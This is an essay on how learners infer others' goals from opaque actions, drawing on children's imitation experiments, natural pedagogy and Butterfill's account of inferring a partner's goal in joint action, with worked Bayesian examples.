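Learning what the cut does has helped the apprentice only a little, but a change of circumstances could help her much more. One morning the baker makes only one loaf. Someone who cuts loaves to tell them apart would have little reason to cut this one, so the apprentice lowers the likelihood of a cut under that goal to 0.1. If the baker still cuts the loaf, the probability that she does it to prevent cracks rises to (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 0.93.

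In "ghost" experiments, researchers make an effect happen without anyone visibly causing it. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* cites these experiments as evidence that, in more elaborate tasks, it is easier to learn what actions achieve by watching another individual act than by seeing only the result.

### Seeing what stays the same

Infants seem to notice when an agent keeps reaching the same end by different routes. In Woodward's experiments, infants under a year old responded differently to a rigid rod touching a toy than to a hand grasping one. *Reasoning about Instrumental and Communicative Agency in Human Infancy* (Gergely and Jacob, 2012) describes a later experiment by Biro and Leslie in which a rod approached a toy from several angles and picked it up by three different parts. Six-month-olds then looked longer when the rod went to a different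 toy. They may have inferred from the varied approaches that the rod's goal was the toy rather than a particular path, though the rod also lifted the toy, which could explain why the results differed from Woodward's.

An observer can apply similar reasoning to the steps of a longer action. For example, someone making a peanut butter sandwich wipes her hands and then turns the lid of the jar anticlockwise. After seeing this once, you might think that wiping your hands is part of opening a jar. After several viewings, you notice that she always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes her hands, so the wiping probably isn't necessary. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) gives this example and tests whether preschool children reason this way.

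An experimenter showed 81 children, averaging four and a half years old, a toy that could play music. She said she hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking on the toy, stretching it and rolling it, and performed each sequence twice. She acted pleased when the music played and disappointed when it didn't. Someone was triggering the music remotely. Each child then had a turn, and the music played as soon as the child performed the action that had always come last, here called C.

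Each child saw one of three patterns. The letters in the table stand for actions, and a plus sign means that music followed.

| Demonstrations | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only BC | Did only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC+, DEC, ABC+, EDC, ABC+ | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| ABC+, ADC+, DBC+, AEC+, EBC+ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

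In the top row, A always came before BC when the music played, so the children had no evidence that they could leave A out, and most of them copied everything. In the middle row, the first action varied, but B and C were always there when the music played. Seven of the 27 children did only B and C, although nobody had shown them BC on its own. Confusion about a more complicated display can't easily explain this, because the children in the bottom row saw the same actions, with music every time, and eight of them did only C.

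### Working out which steps matter

Buchsbaum and colleagues compared the children with a Bayesian model. The candidate causes are all the sequences demonstrated and all their endings, so ABC contributes ABC, BC and C. A hypothesis is a set of these sequences, each assumed to be enough to start the music. The likelihood is 1 if the hypothesis fits everything the learner has seen and 0 otherwise.

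The prior is more interesting. The model builds each hypothesis by deciding separately whether to include each candidate sequence, with this probability:

P(include) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × e^(−β(n − 2)))

Here n is the number of actions in the sequence. A π below 0.5 represents an expectation that few ways exist to produce the effect. A β above 0 favours longer sequences, on the assumption that adults don't usually do things for no reason. The children's behaviour was best fitted by π = 0.1 and β = 1.4. With these values, the probability of including a sequence is about 0.31 if it has three actions, 0.10 if it has two and 0.03 if it has one.

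Suppose that ABC and DBC both produce music. A learner could explain this by supposing that BC works, that C works, or that ABC and DBC both work separately. The model weighs up all the hypotheses and then picks a sequence to try, with these probabilities:

| BC | ABC | DBC | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

BC ranks highest because it accounts for both successes by itself and includes more of the adult's actions than C does. If DBC had produced no music, BC and C would both be ruled out and the model would choose ABC with certainty.

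The model's predictions correlated closely with the children's choices (r = 0.93), though Buchsbaum and colleagues had chosen its two parameters to fit those choices. They also point out that each child gave only one response. The proportion of children making each choice might match the model's probabilities because each child weighs several possibilities, or because different children settle on different answers.

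The task was easier than watching a baker in one respect, because the experimenter named the actions and performed them one at a time. In ordinary life, an observer also has to decide where one action stops and the next begins. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (Buchsbaum, 2012) describes studies in which adults watched continuous movement and worked out both where the actions were divided and what effects they had at the same time.

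### A demonstrator who knows how the toy works

In a second experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues reused the demonstrations from the middle row of the first table, but the experimenter told 27 new children that she was going to show them how her toy worked, and she treated each outcome as expected. Fourteen children copied a whole successful sequence and 13 did something else. None did only BC, compared with seven when the demonstrator was ignorant.

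This makes sense if the children were asking themselves why she had chosen those actions. Someone who is trying things out might do three actions when two would be enough. A teacher who knew that BC was enough could simply have shown BC, so her decision to show three actions every time suggests that all three are needed. The extended model expresses this by assuming that a teacher prefers demonstrations that lead the learner to the truth:

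P(teacher shows a | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | a and its effect)

Here a is a sequence of actions and h is the correct hypothesis. This model fitted the new results with the old parameter values (r = 0.99). That is better evidence than the first fit, although the model had only a few kinds of response to predict. The clearest change was that BC disappeared. The number of whole sequences rose only from 10 to 14, and about half the children did something else.

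An observer who trusts a teacher therefore learns from what the teacher leaves out as well as from what she does. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching makes learning faster by limiting, "for better and for worse", the possibilities that children consider. This can be a disadvantage because a child who assumes that a teacher has shown her everything important has less reason to look for anything else.

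### Natural pedagogy

Infants can't understand an adult who says she is teaching them, as the preschoolers could, but they may recognise teaching in another way. *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation* (Csibra and Gergely, 2011) proposes that humans have evolved a system, called natural pedagogy, for passing on cultural knowledge through communication. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (Mattos and Hinzen, 2015) identifies three parts to it. Infants are sensitive to ostensive cues, such as eye contact, which indicate that someone is addressing them. They then expect the person to refer to something. And they tend to take what the person conveys as information about a whole kind of thing, not just the object in front of them.

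Suppose the baker looks at the apprentice, calls her name, and then makes the cut. The apprentice still can't see what the cut does. But if she takes it as a demonstration, she has reason to think the cut is worth learning and applies to other loaves too. Gergely and Jacob call a belief "deferential" if a person accepts it on the authority of its source. Such a belief can be reasonable even if the person doesn't fully understand it.

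*The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)* explains why recognising a demonstration could be hard for an infant. On one influential analysis of communication, the audience has to recognise that the speaker intends them to recognise her intention to inform. Jacob thinks natural pedagogy avoids most of this difficulty by breaking the ability down into simpler ones, starting with an automatic response to cues like eye contact.

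Tatone and Csibra, in *Learning in and about opaque worlds*, argue that human teaching could hardly work without ostensive cues. Infants learn from adults before they understand language, so adults cannot rely on words to announce that they are about to teach. Much of what infants have to learn also concerns tools and customs whose workings and purposes are both hard to see. By contrast, a young animal could recognise what was worth learning without such cues if it had only a few things to learn and they all led to something obviously valuable, such as food. The argument explains why ostensive cues would be useful, but experiments are needed to show whether infants use them.

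### The head-touch experiments

The best-known evidence is a 1988 experiment in which Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same. No infant in a control group did it spontaneously. This is puzzling if infants expect people to act efficiently, since using a hand is easier.

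Gergely, Bekkering and Király adapted the experiment in 2002. The adult spoke to the infant, pretended to be cold and wrapped a blanket round her shoulders. She then touched the lamp with her head, holding the blanket closed with both hands for some infants and leaving her hands free on the table for others. Jacob reports that 69% of infants copied the head touch when her hands were free, but only 21% did when her hands were occupied. The infants seemed to treat the head touch as a deliberate choice when her hands were free and as a workaround when they weren't.

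In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely later criticised this explanation, which two of them had helped to propose. Infants who had seen the adult's hands free also had free hands themselves, so a principle of efficient action should have led them to touch the lamp only by hand. The original explanation was that they copied the head touch to find out what good reason the adult had for it. Király and colleagues object that this makes the principle impossible to refute, because both copying and not copying would support it.

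They propose instead that the infants copied because the adult was communicating with them. To test this, they showed the head touch to 69 infants aged 14 months in one of two settings. In the communicative setting, the adult sat opposite the infant, called the infant's name and made eye contact between touches. In the other, the infant was playing with a parent about two metres away when the adult came in. She rang a buzzer to get the infant's attention, but never looked at or spoke to the infant. Ten minutes after the demonstration, the infants had 20 seconds with the lamp. Bringing the head within 10 centimetres of the lamp counted as an attempt.

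| Setting | Adult's hands | Infants who attempted the head touch |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative | Free | 11 of 17 (64.7%) |
| Communicative | Occupied | 4 of 17 (23.5%) |
| No communication | Free | 5 of 17 (29.4%) |
| No communication | Occupied | 8 of 18 (44.4%) |

The original difference between free and occupied hands appeared again in the communicative setting (p = 0.018) but was not significant without communication (p = 0.489). Gergely and Csibra had reported a similar pattern in 2005.

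With the cues, 64.7% of infants copied the free-handed adult, compared with 29.4% without them. Király and colleagues tested the interaction between setting and whether the adult's hands were free (p = 0.012), but did not test this difference by itself. A Fisher exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance. Overall, copying was only slightly more common with the cues (15 of 34 infants) than without them (13 of 35). The experiment better supports the claim that cues affect how infants interpret an odd action than the claim that cues simply increase copying.

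Király and colleagues suggest that infants who receive the cues look for something relevant to learn about the lamp. When the adult's hands are busy, the blanket explains why she used her head, so infants need only learn that touching the lamp lights it. When her hands are free, contact alone doesn't explain the head touch, so infants learn that one is supposed to touch the lamp with the head. They stop requiring the means to be efficient, but they still look for an end.

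Two details fit this account. All the infants used their hands first, so they knew an easier way to light the lamp. Those who then used their heads didn't copy the exact movement. Only three of the 28 began with the forehead, while ten used their mouths. They seem to have learned "touch it with your head" as a step in its own right.

In another experiment, the adult gave the usual communicative cues with her hands free but stopped about two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark. Only one of 14 infants copied her. The cues weren't enough when the action had no visible effect.

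### Other reasons for copying

Researchers have replicated the difference between free and occupied hands several times, though its meaning is less certain. Király and colleagues list four studies besides their own, with infants of 12 and 14 months and a variety of tasks.

Infants might copy to be sociable. The adult who demonstrated the head touch was in the room for the infants' turn in the communicative setting, but had left in the other setting. Király and colleagues therefore gave the communicative demonstration to more infants and tested them a week later. Nine of 13 copied with the adult present and nine of 18 with her absent. The difference isn't significant, but the groups were too small to exclude a moderate effect of her presence. Social motives do affect copying at age four. In a study by Nielsen and Blank, children copied unnecessary steps more often in front of the adult who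 had demonstrated them than in front of one who had left them out.

Familiarity with the adult is harder to exclude. The infants in the communicative setting had just interacted with her, while the others saw someone walk in and ignore them. Testing infants after the adult has left doesn't help, because it doesn't change how well they knew her during the demonstration. To exclude familiarity, an experiment would need a familiar adult who gives no cues and a stranger who does.

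Markus Paulus and his colleagues proposed another explanation, that seeing an action automatically activates the infant's motor system, and that the infant's response then depends on what it is physically able to do. Király and colleagues reply that the movements were the same in both settings, so this account doesn't predict that communication would matter. The infants' loose versions of the head touch also don't look like automatic copies.

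The strongest challenge to rational imitation may come from Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012). In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, they suggested that infants who saw occupied hands copied less because something else in the scene distracted them. When the researchers changed how noticeable the surrounding details were, they got the opposite of the results that rational imitation predicts. Király and colleagues reply that infants in all four of their groups looked at the adult for about the same time. This reply is incomplete because looking time doesn't show whether an infant was attending to the adult's head or to the blanket.

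There is a similar dispute about ostensive cues in general. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object if she first looked them in the eye or if she looked down and shivered, but not if she merely looked down. So eye contact may work by attracting the infant's attention, not by signalling that the adult is communicating. The head-touch results are some evidence against this, because the buzzer also attracted attention.

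*Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* cites one study in which five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult communicated with them, and another in which three-year-olds copied a new action without any cues. Ostensive cues therefore aren't necessary for copying at those ages. Researchers also disagree about where sensitivity to these cues comes from. Heyes explains in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy* that, according to the theory of natural pedagogy, infants inherit it genetically as an adaptation for being taught. *The cultural evolution of teaching* rejects the evidence for this and attributes children's receptivity to more general social dispositions.

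### The cost of trusting a demonstrator

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) showed how far children will follow a demonstrator when they can see that part of what she does is useless. The experiment used a box with one hole on top and another at the front. The demonstrator removed a bolt from the top, pushed a stick into the hole and hit a barrier, which achieved nothing. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. One version of the box was opaque. The other was transparent, so anyone watching could see the barrier stop the stick.

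The participants were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Half of each group started with one box and half with the other. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Participants | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
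| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque and mostly left it out when the box was transparent. Those that started with the transparent box continued to leave the step out when given the opaque one, apparently because they remembered what they had learned. In separate tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, which suggests that they understood why contact mattered.

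The children kept poking the top hole even when the experimenter left the room. She left because children in a pilot study had said that the game was about copying. She told the children in the main study that they could do whatever they thought necessary and that she wouldn't be able to see them. Horner and Whiten think the children could probably see that the step was useless, since other research shows that children of this age understand such things. They suggest that children pay more attention than chimpanzees to what a demonstrator does, and that these children may have thought the useless step was deliberate.

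This behaviour is called over-imitation. There is some support for the idea that children mistakenly think the extra step helps. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, Frick and colleagues found that children copied an irrelevant step less when the adult used a different tool for it. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator used one stick for both holes, which may have made the top hole seem important. But mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation. Király and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Kenward in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary, apparently because they thought this was how one ought to do it.

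Over-imitation isn't a mistake if children are learning a custom. Eating with a fork is less efficient than eating with your hands, but a child who concluded that the fork was unnecessary would have failed to learn the custom. Over-imitation misleads children when the demonstrator is only careless or acting out of habit, because they then think a useless step helps achieve the goal.

Trust can also lead an infant to infer too much from a single episode. Jacob describes a study by Topál and colleagues in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container while ten-month-olds watched, and then hid it under another. When the adult had made eye contact, smiled and talked to the infants, 86% kept searching under the first container. When she faced away, 43% did, and when she was behind a curtain, 36% did. Topál and colleagues suggest that the cues made infants think they were learning where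 toys of this kind belong, when the adult was only hiding one toy.

Children's trust in demonstrators has limits. Király and colleagues cite a finding by Pinkham and Jaswal that children who already knew how to work an object didn't learn a less efficient method, even from an adult who gave ostensive cues. In another study, three-year-olds left out irrelevant actions when the demonstrator said "Oops" after them. Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, tested 39 children and 21 monkeys on a two-step task, and conclude that only the children combined social and physical information sensibly. Trust helps learners most when they know little about a task, though they are then also least able to notice a useless step.

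### What each kind of evidence requires

To learn from a result, an observer has to see it and connect it with the action. That is easy with a lamp but hard with whisky, which appears long after the distiller wets the grain. An observer can sometimes infer the goal from a failed attempt. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites evidence that 18-month-olds who see someone try and fail will complete the action themselves. But the infants can presumably do this only because they can tell what the attempt would have achieved, and an observer can't tell that when the means are opaque.

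Repetition helps only if something varies. If a baker cuts every loaf the same way in the same circumstances, the apprentice gets no new evidence about which parts of the routine matter. She has to see what happens without a step to find out whether it is necessary. Finding out which effect the baker wants may take a different occasion, one on which bakers with different goals would act differently. An uncut loaf that bursts shows her what cutting does. If the baker still cuts the loaf when baking only one, that is evidence of what the cutting is for.

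A demonstration can replace some of this watching, but it requires a teacher who knows the technique and wants to teach it, and a learner who recognises both. The distiller may be too busy, or may prefer to keep his methods secret. Even a willing teacher may not reveal the goal. For example, an infant can learn that people light this lamp with their heads without learning the advantage of not using a hand.

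The experiments also provide less evidence about how observers discover goals than they might seem to. Buchsbaum and colleagues told the children that the aim was to make music, and Király and colleagues' infants saw the lamp light up. In each case the outcome was obvious and the children had to work out how to produce it. Knowing how to produce it would help them with teleological inference later, when they saw a stranger do the same thing, but they would still have to consider what else the stranger might want. An observer lacks the evidence that repetition, results and teaching provide if she sees an unfamiliar action once, before its result, and from someone who isn't teaching her. She may have another source of evidence if she can expect the agent to act jointly with her.

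## Inferring a partner's goal from the expectation of joint action

An apprentice who sees a baker make a single unexplained cut has little evidence of the baker's goal. But suppose the apprentice is trying to keep her own loaf from bursting, and the baker catches her eye, smiles, comes over and cuts it. She still doesn't know what cuts do to bread, but she knows her own goal, and the baker seems to be joining in. She may be able to conclude that the baker shares that goal.

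Butterfill proposed this inference to get around the problem of opaque means. It depends on what he calls a distributive goal, which people who act together have in common.

### Distributive goals

An outcome is a distributive goal of several people's actions if each person's actions are directed to it and all of them could succeed in bringing it about together. In Butterfill's example, some gardeners find a turnip that is too big for any one of them to pull up easily. Each intends that they all pull it up, and each starts pulling. Getting the turnip out of the ground is a distributive goal of their actions.

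The gardeners don't have to be thinking about the group. If each intends to pull the turnip up or help to pull it up, and would be satisfied either way, the turnip's removal is still a distributive goal. It wouldn't be one if each gardener were determined to pull the turnip up alone, because they couldn't all succeed.

The gardeners don't have to know about each other either. If the turnip were gigantic and the night dark and stormy, each might think he was the only one there. They would still have a distributive goal, but on most accounts they wouldn't be acting jointly, because joint action usually requires some awareness of acting with others.

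The inference depends on the converse claim that people who act jointly have a distributive goal. Butterfill thinks this is true on almost any account of joint action, though he mentions two definitions on which it isn't obvious. One of them, a working definition from the psychologists Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, covers any social interaction in which people coordinate their actions to change their surroundings. Butterfill leaves open what else joint action involves.

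### Collective goals

In later lecture notes, *Your goal is my goal*, Butterfill uses collective goals instead. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) introduce the idea with an example in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*. When leaves fall from a tree, each leaf falls, but when leaves block a drain, there may be no single leaf that blocks it, because they block it together. Actions can similarly be directed to an outcome together. A patient vandal might try to block a drain by dropping one cigarette end into it every day, knowing that no single one will be enough. Several vandals could also do this between them.

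An outcome is a collective goal of several actions if they are directed to it together, not just separately. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that something must coordinate the actions in a way that would normally help bring about the outcome. This could be an intention or, among ants, a scent trail.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia illustrate the difference between distributive and collective goals with a bear hunt. Two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain track the same bear, unaware of each other. Both shoot it at the same moment, and it dies of the combined wounds. The bear's death was a distributive goal of their actions but not a collective one, because nothing coordinated the two hunts. If two friends had gone out together, hidden in a tree and fired the same shots, the bear's death would have been a collective goal. Butterfill and Sinigaglia admit that people's intuitions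 differ about which of these pairs act jointly, so they don't rely on such cases to settle what joint action is.

Collective goals bring the inference closer to joint action because they exclude cases like the gardeners in the dark. The lecture notes define joint action as action with a collective goal and assume that an observer can identify a joint action without ascribing mental states.

The lecture notes *Origins of Mind* describe one woman holding up a glass while another pours prosecco. Their actions are collectively directed to filling the glass, but it doesn't follow that holding the glass is by itself directed to filling it. So when a goal is collective, an observer can safely conclude only that her partner's actions *together with her own* will be directed to her goal. That is usually enough to make sense of a puzzling movement.

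### Avoiding a circle

In a simple version of the inference, I know that our actions have a distributive goal and I know the goal of mine, so I can infer the goal of yours. But I would normally have to know your goal already to know that our actions have a goal in common.

Butterfill's solution is that people often show they are ready to act jointly before it is clear what they are going to do. He imagines a father struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus in a street too noisy for talking. A passing stranger takes hold of the front wheels, looks him in the eye, raises her eyebrows and smiles. The father can tell that she is about to act jointly with him. If she is, their actions will have a goal in common. He is set on getting the pram onto the bus, so that must be the goal.

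Butterfill calls this inference your-goal-is-my-goal. In slightly simpler words than his, it runs:

1. You are about to try to do something or other jointly with me.
2. I won't change the one goal that my actions will be directed to.
3. So that goal will be a goal of your actions too.

The words "something or other" in premise 1 keep the reasoning from being circular, because the father can know that the stranger wants to do something with him without knowing what. Premise 2 is needed because joint action by itself implies only that their goals will match, which could also happen if the father gave up on the bus and helped the stranger with a plan of her own.

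Neither premise is about what the stranger's movements can achieve, so an observer may be able to use your-goal-is-my-goal even if she lacks the knowledge of means and ends that teleological inference requires. She does have to be someone the agent might act with.

Butterfill doesn't claim that people consciously reason in this way. He suggests that it may be enough for someone to reliably detect that she is in a situation where the premises are true, even if she couldn't state them.

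### Recognising readiness to act jointly

Premise 1 would be useless if the father could recognise an offer to act jointly only by working out what the offer was for. The pram example makes this hard to judge, because a stranger who takes hold of the wheels has already given a strong hint about the goal. A clearer case is a friend who catches your eye from across a room, grins and beckons. You can tell that she wants to do something with you even if you have no idea what. Butterfill compares such cues to expressions of emotion. You can often see that someone is angry without knowing why.

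The cues he means are facial expressions, engaging gestures and movements that synchronise with one's own. An observer sometimes does not need them. A child struggling with a coat among relatives can assume that someone will help, and in some places a passenger struggling with luggage can too. These customs vary, so travellers who rely on the ones they know from home may misjudge the people around them.

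Cues can also be ambiguous. Eye contact and raised eyebrows may be a greeting, or an ostensive cue that someone is about to demonstrate something. Suppose the baker catches the apprentice's eye and then cuts her *own* loaf. She may be showing the apprentice how she marks her bread. The apprentice will wrongly ascribe her own goal to the baker if she mistakes this for an offer to act jointly.

People can also fake cues. A thief might smile and lift the front wheels to get at the bag hanging from the pram. Premise 1 is then false, though the father has the same reason to believe it as he would with an honest stranger. Butterfill claims only that the cues are reliable enough to give knowledge in some cases. How much an observer should trust them depends on how often people around her fake them, so a toddler at home can probably trust them more than a tourist at a busy station can.

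### Knowing and keeping one's own goal

Premise 2 can fail, even though people usually know what they are trying to do. The father might be undecided between getting onto this bus and waiting for an emptier one. He then can't infer from the stranger's smile which of these she has in mind, because he has no settled goal to ascribe to her.

He might also be too accommodating. Suppose he sees the stranger handle the pram oddly, guesses that she wants it out of the doorway, and starts to move it aside for her. He has changed his goal, so premise 2 is false. The inference works best for people who are committed to what they are doing.

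The premise also refers to a *single* goal. Someone who offers you a game of tennis shares your goal of playing a match, but not your goal of winning it. The father might want to get onto the bus and keep the twins asleep. The stranger's offer gives him good reason to think she shares the first goal, but much less reason to think she'll be gentle.

### What the partner has to get right

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, because the stranger may have misidentified the father's goal. If the pram is stuck in the doorway, she may think he is trying to get off. She will then pull while he pushes, even though she wants to help and he does not intend to change his goal. If she also infers his goal from her own, they will both be wrong.

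Butterfill replies that an observer doesn't always have to consider this possibility. Stereotypes, conventions or the simplicity of a situation can make someone's goal obvious, as when a tired man pushes a pram towards the open door of a bus.

The stranger also has to accept the father's goal. Butterfill considers a partner who knows what you are trying to do, disapproves of it, and offers to act with you to divert you to another goal. He answers that attempting a joint action is reasonable only if the other person can work out what its goal would be. So if no other goal should be apparent to you, and your partner has done nothing to draw attention to one, you can reasonably ignore the possibility of a diversion.

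He illustrates this with two kitchens. In a tidy one, you are chopping a large pile of carrots, and anyone who picks up a knife beside you is presumably going to help. In a cluttered one, you are surrounded by half-prepared ingredients for several dishes, and a helper could easily intend to work on another dish. Your inference about the helper's goal is weaker in the second kitchen, though your own goal may be just as definite.

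This reply works for open diversions, but someone who secretly wants to divert you has good reason not to draw attention to her real goal. However, it's doubtful that she is attempting a joint action, since she doesn't intend the two of you to pursue a common goal that you could know about. Secret diversion is therefore better treated as a fake offer, which makes premise 1 false. Either way, the father has to judge how likely a secret diversion is.

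### Sharing an end but not every step

Partners often do different things, so a shared end may not explain what each is doing at a given moment. The woman holding the glass is trying to keep it steady, while the woman pouring is trying to aim the bottle. If the pourer applied your-goal-is-my-goal to the individual steps, she would conclude that her partner was also trying to aim the bottle.

An action can have several goals in a chain, so the solution is to apply the inference to the goal the partners share. The conclusion is that the father's goal will be one of the goals of the stranger's actions. She may lift the wheels to clear the kerb, clear the kerb to get the pram onto the bus, and want the pram on the bus so that she can get on herself. The inference identifies the goal they share, but not the steps before it or her reasons for pursuing it.

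This limits what the father can predict. He can expect the stranger to do things that help get the pram onto the bus, but he may not know whether she will lift, turn or tip it. Partners who share a goal can even get in each other's way. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one wants it yellow and the other wants it blue. Each would be right that the other's goal was a painted house, but wouldn't know from this which colour the other wanted.

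### Does joint action already require mindreading?

Bratman uses the house painters to show that joint action involves more than a common end. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if three conditions hold. Each intends that they paint it. Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and through plans that fit together. All of this is common knowledge between them.

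These conditions involve a lot of mindreading, because each person has intentions about the other's intentions. If every joint action were like this, an infant who can't yet think about intentions couldn't act jointly, and so couldn't use your-goal-is-my-goal. It might be available mainly to people who, like adults, can think about intentions and would often have other ways to identify a partner's goal.

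Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, raises a related problem for several psychologists' proposal that acting jointly helps children learn to understand minds. Joint action can't do much to explain how children come to understand minds if they must already have a sophisticated understanding of them to act jointly.

Butterfill notes that Bratman's conditions are meant to be sufficient, so there may be other ways to share an intention. Colleagues who have lunch at the same place and time every day can coordinate their plans by habit, without thinking about each other's intentions. But habit helps less when the goal is new or the partner is unfamiliar, and young children sometimes act jointly in both situations.

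His alternative is a simpler kind of joint action, based on what he calls shared goals. Suppose Amin and Bertram are going to move a large barrel into a boat. They share this goal if:

- the actions of both are, or will be, directed to getting the barrel into the boat;
- each can identify the other without relying on the fact that he is the other barrel-mover;
- each expects the other to act towards this goal;
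- each expects the barrel to end up in the boat as a result of both their efforts.

In favourable circumstances these expectations can coordinate what Amin and Bertram do without either having to think about the other's intentions. Their expectations are about actions and outcomes, like those infants seem to have when they watch a ball jump over a barrier. Amin and Bertram's expectations don't have to amount to knowledge.

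The third condition doesn't bring back the circle, because premise 1 is only that the stranger is about to *attempt* a joint action. The father can't expect her to act towards his goal until he knows that she shares it, but he can recognise the attempt from her expression, infer her goal, and then form that expectation. She needs a similar expectation about him, and can get it by watching him struggle with the pram.

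Shared goals don't guarantee cooperation. Butterfill describes two people who have the job of wiping a table, each desperate to do it without the other. Both may expect their combined efforts to clean the table, and still sabotage each other. Each would be right about the other's goal but wrong to expect any help.

Some evidence suggests that young children's joint actions don't fit Bratman's account. *Origins of Mind* describes a study by Paulus and colleagues in which one person had to pass a tool so that another could use the correct end. Three- and five-year-olds planned ahead when they acted alone, but didn't allow for the other person's part. Seven-year-olds did, though they needed practice. Warneken and colleagues got better results from five-year-olds in another task, so it's uncertain when children start to do this. But twelve-month-olds already try to restart a game of peekaboo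 when a parent gets distracted, and it seems unlikely that they do this by fitting their plans together with the parent's.

Butterfill concludes that there is more than one kind of joint action, and that Bratman may be right about one of them. Others disagree. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that all joint action involves a collective intention, which she explains in terms of a special kind of mutual obligation. Even if a view like hers or Bratman's were correct, an infant might still be able to use the inference. Premise 1 is about what the partner attempts, and an adult can attempt to act jointly with a child who can't yet do her part. The child would only have to respond reliably to the adult's cues. But we could no longer say that she and the adult were acting jointly.

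Schönherr (2016), in *What's so Special About Interaction in Social Cognition?*, takes the pram case to show that joint action makes it easy to attribute intentions, because joint action often requires people to share them. If your helper intended to turn the pram over or remove its wheels, you wouldn't get it onto the bus. This is a natural way to describe two adults at a bus stop, but Butterfill's own conclusion is about the goal of the stranger's actions, which the father could know without considering her intentions.

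### The stranger tips the pram

Now suppose the stranger starts to tip the pram, which makes no sense to the father. In Butterfill's version, he doesn't realise that tipping it is the only way to get it onto the bus. From her movements alone, he might conclude that she wanted the pram out of her way so she could get on herself. But her smile and raised eyebrows are evidence that she is trying to help.

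Bayes' rule shows how these two pieces of evidence combine. Suppose the only candidate goals are getting the pram onto the bus and getting it out of the way. The father thinks that someone with the first goal would tip the pram with a probability of 0.1, and that someone with the second would tip it with a probability of 0.6. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Before the tipping starts, the stranger's cue has convinced him that she shares his goal with a probability of 0.95. Then:

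P(onto the bus | tipping) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.125 = 0.76

The tipping makes him less confident, but he still thinks that she is probably helping. If her smile had been less convincing and he had started at 0.8, he would have reached the opposite conclusion:

P(onto the bus | tipping) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40

Tipping the pram is six times as likely if she wants it out of the way as if she shares the father's goal. For the shared goal to be at least as probable as the other after she tips it, his prior that she shares his goal must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

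This standard is demanding because the stranger has to be sincere, to have understood what the father is trying to do, and to accept his goal. Suppose he gives each condition a probability of 0.95, given that the earlier ones hold, and assumes that she wants the pram out of the way if any of them fails. The probability that she shares his goal is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86, almost exactly the break-even point. If he gives each a probability of 0.93, the result is about 0.80, and he will conclude from the tipping that she isn't helping.

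Butterfill claims only that the evidence from joint action will *sometimes* outweigh the evidence from the movements. Judging by the numbers, the evidence from joint action has to be strong to do this if the movements seem to serve another goal. It could be much weaker if the father had no idea what tipping did, because the tipping would then not change the probability he held after the cue.

### Learning what tipping is for

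The father can also learn something about prams. So far he has thought that a helper would probably not tip the pram, because he doubts that tipping helps. Suppose he gives "tipping helps" a probability of 0.1. If it does help, someone who wanted the pram on the bus would tip it with a probability of 0.7, and if it doesn't, with a probability of only 1/30. Together these give the likelihood he started with:

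0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.1

Assume that whether tipping helps to get a pram onto a bus makes no difference to someone who wants it out of the way. She would tip it with a probability of 0.6 in either case. With the prior of 0.95 from the stranger's cue:

P(tipping helps | tipping) = 0.1 × (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) / 0.125 = 0.0695 / 0.125 ≈ 0.56

So the father's belief that tipping helps rises from 0.1 to 0.56 before he has seen whether it works. If he had initially thought the two goals were equally likely, that belief would have risen only to 0.19. The table shows how both beliefs depend on the strength of the cue.

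| Probability of "onto the bus" before the tipping | "Onto the bus" after the tipping | "Tipping helps" after the tipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.86 (6/7) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The tipping surprises the father. Either the stranger isn't helping, or tipping does something he didn't know about. The more certain he is that she is helping, the more he should favour the second explanation.

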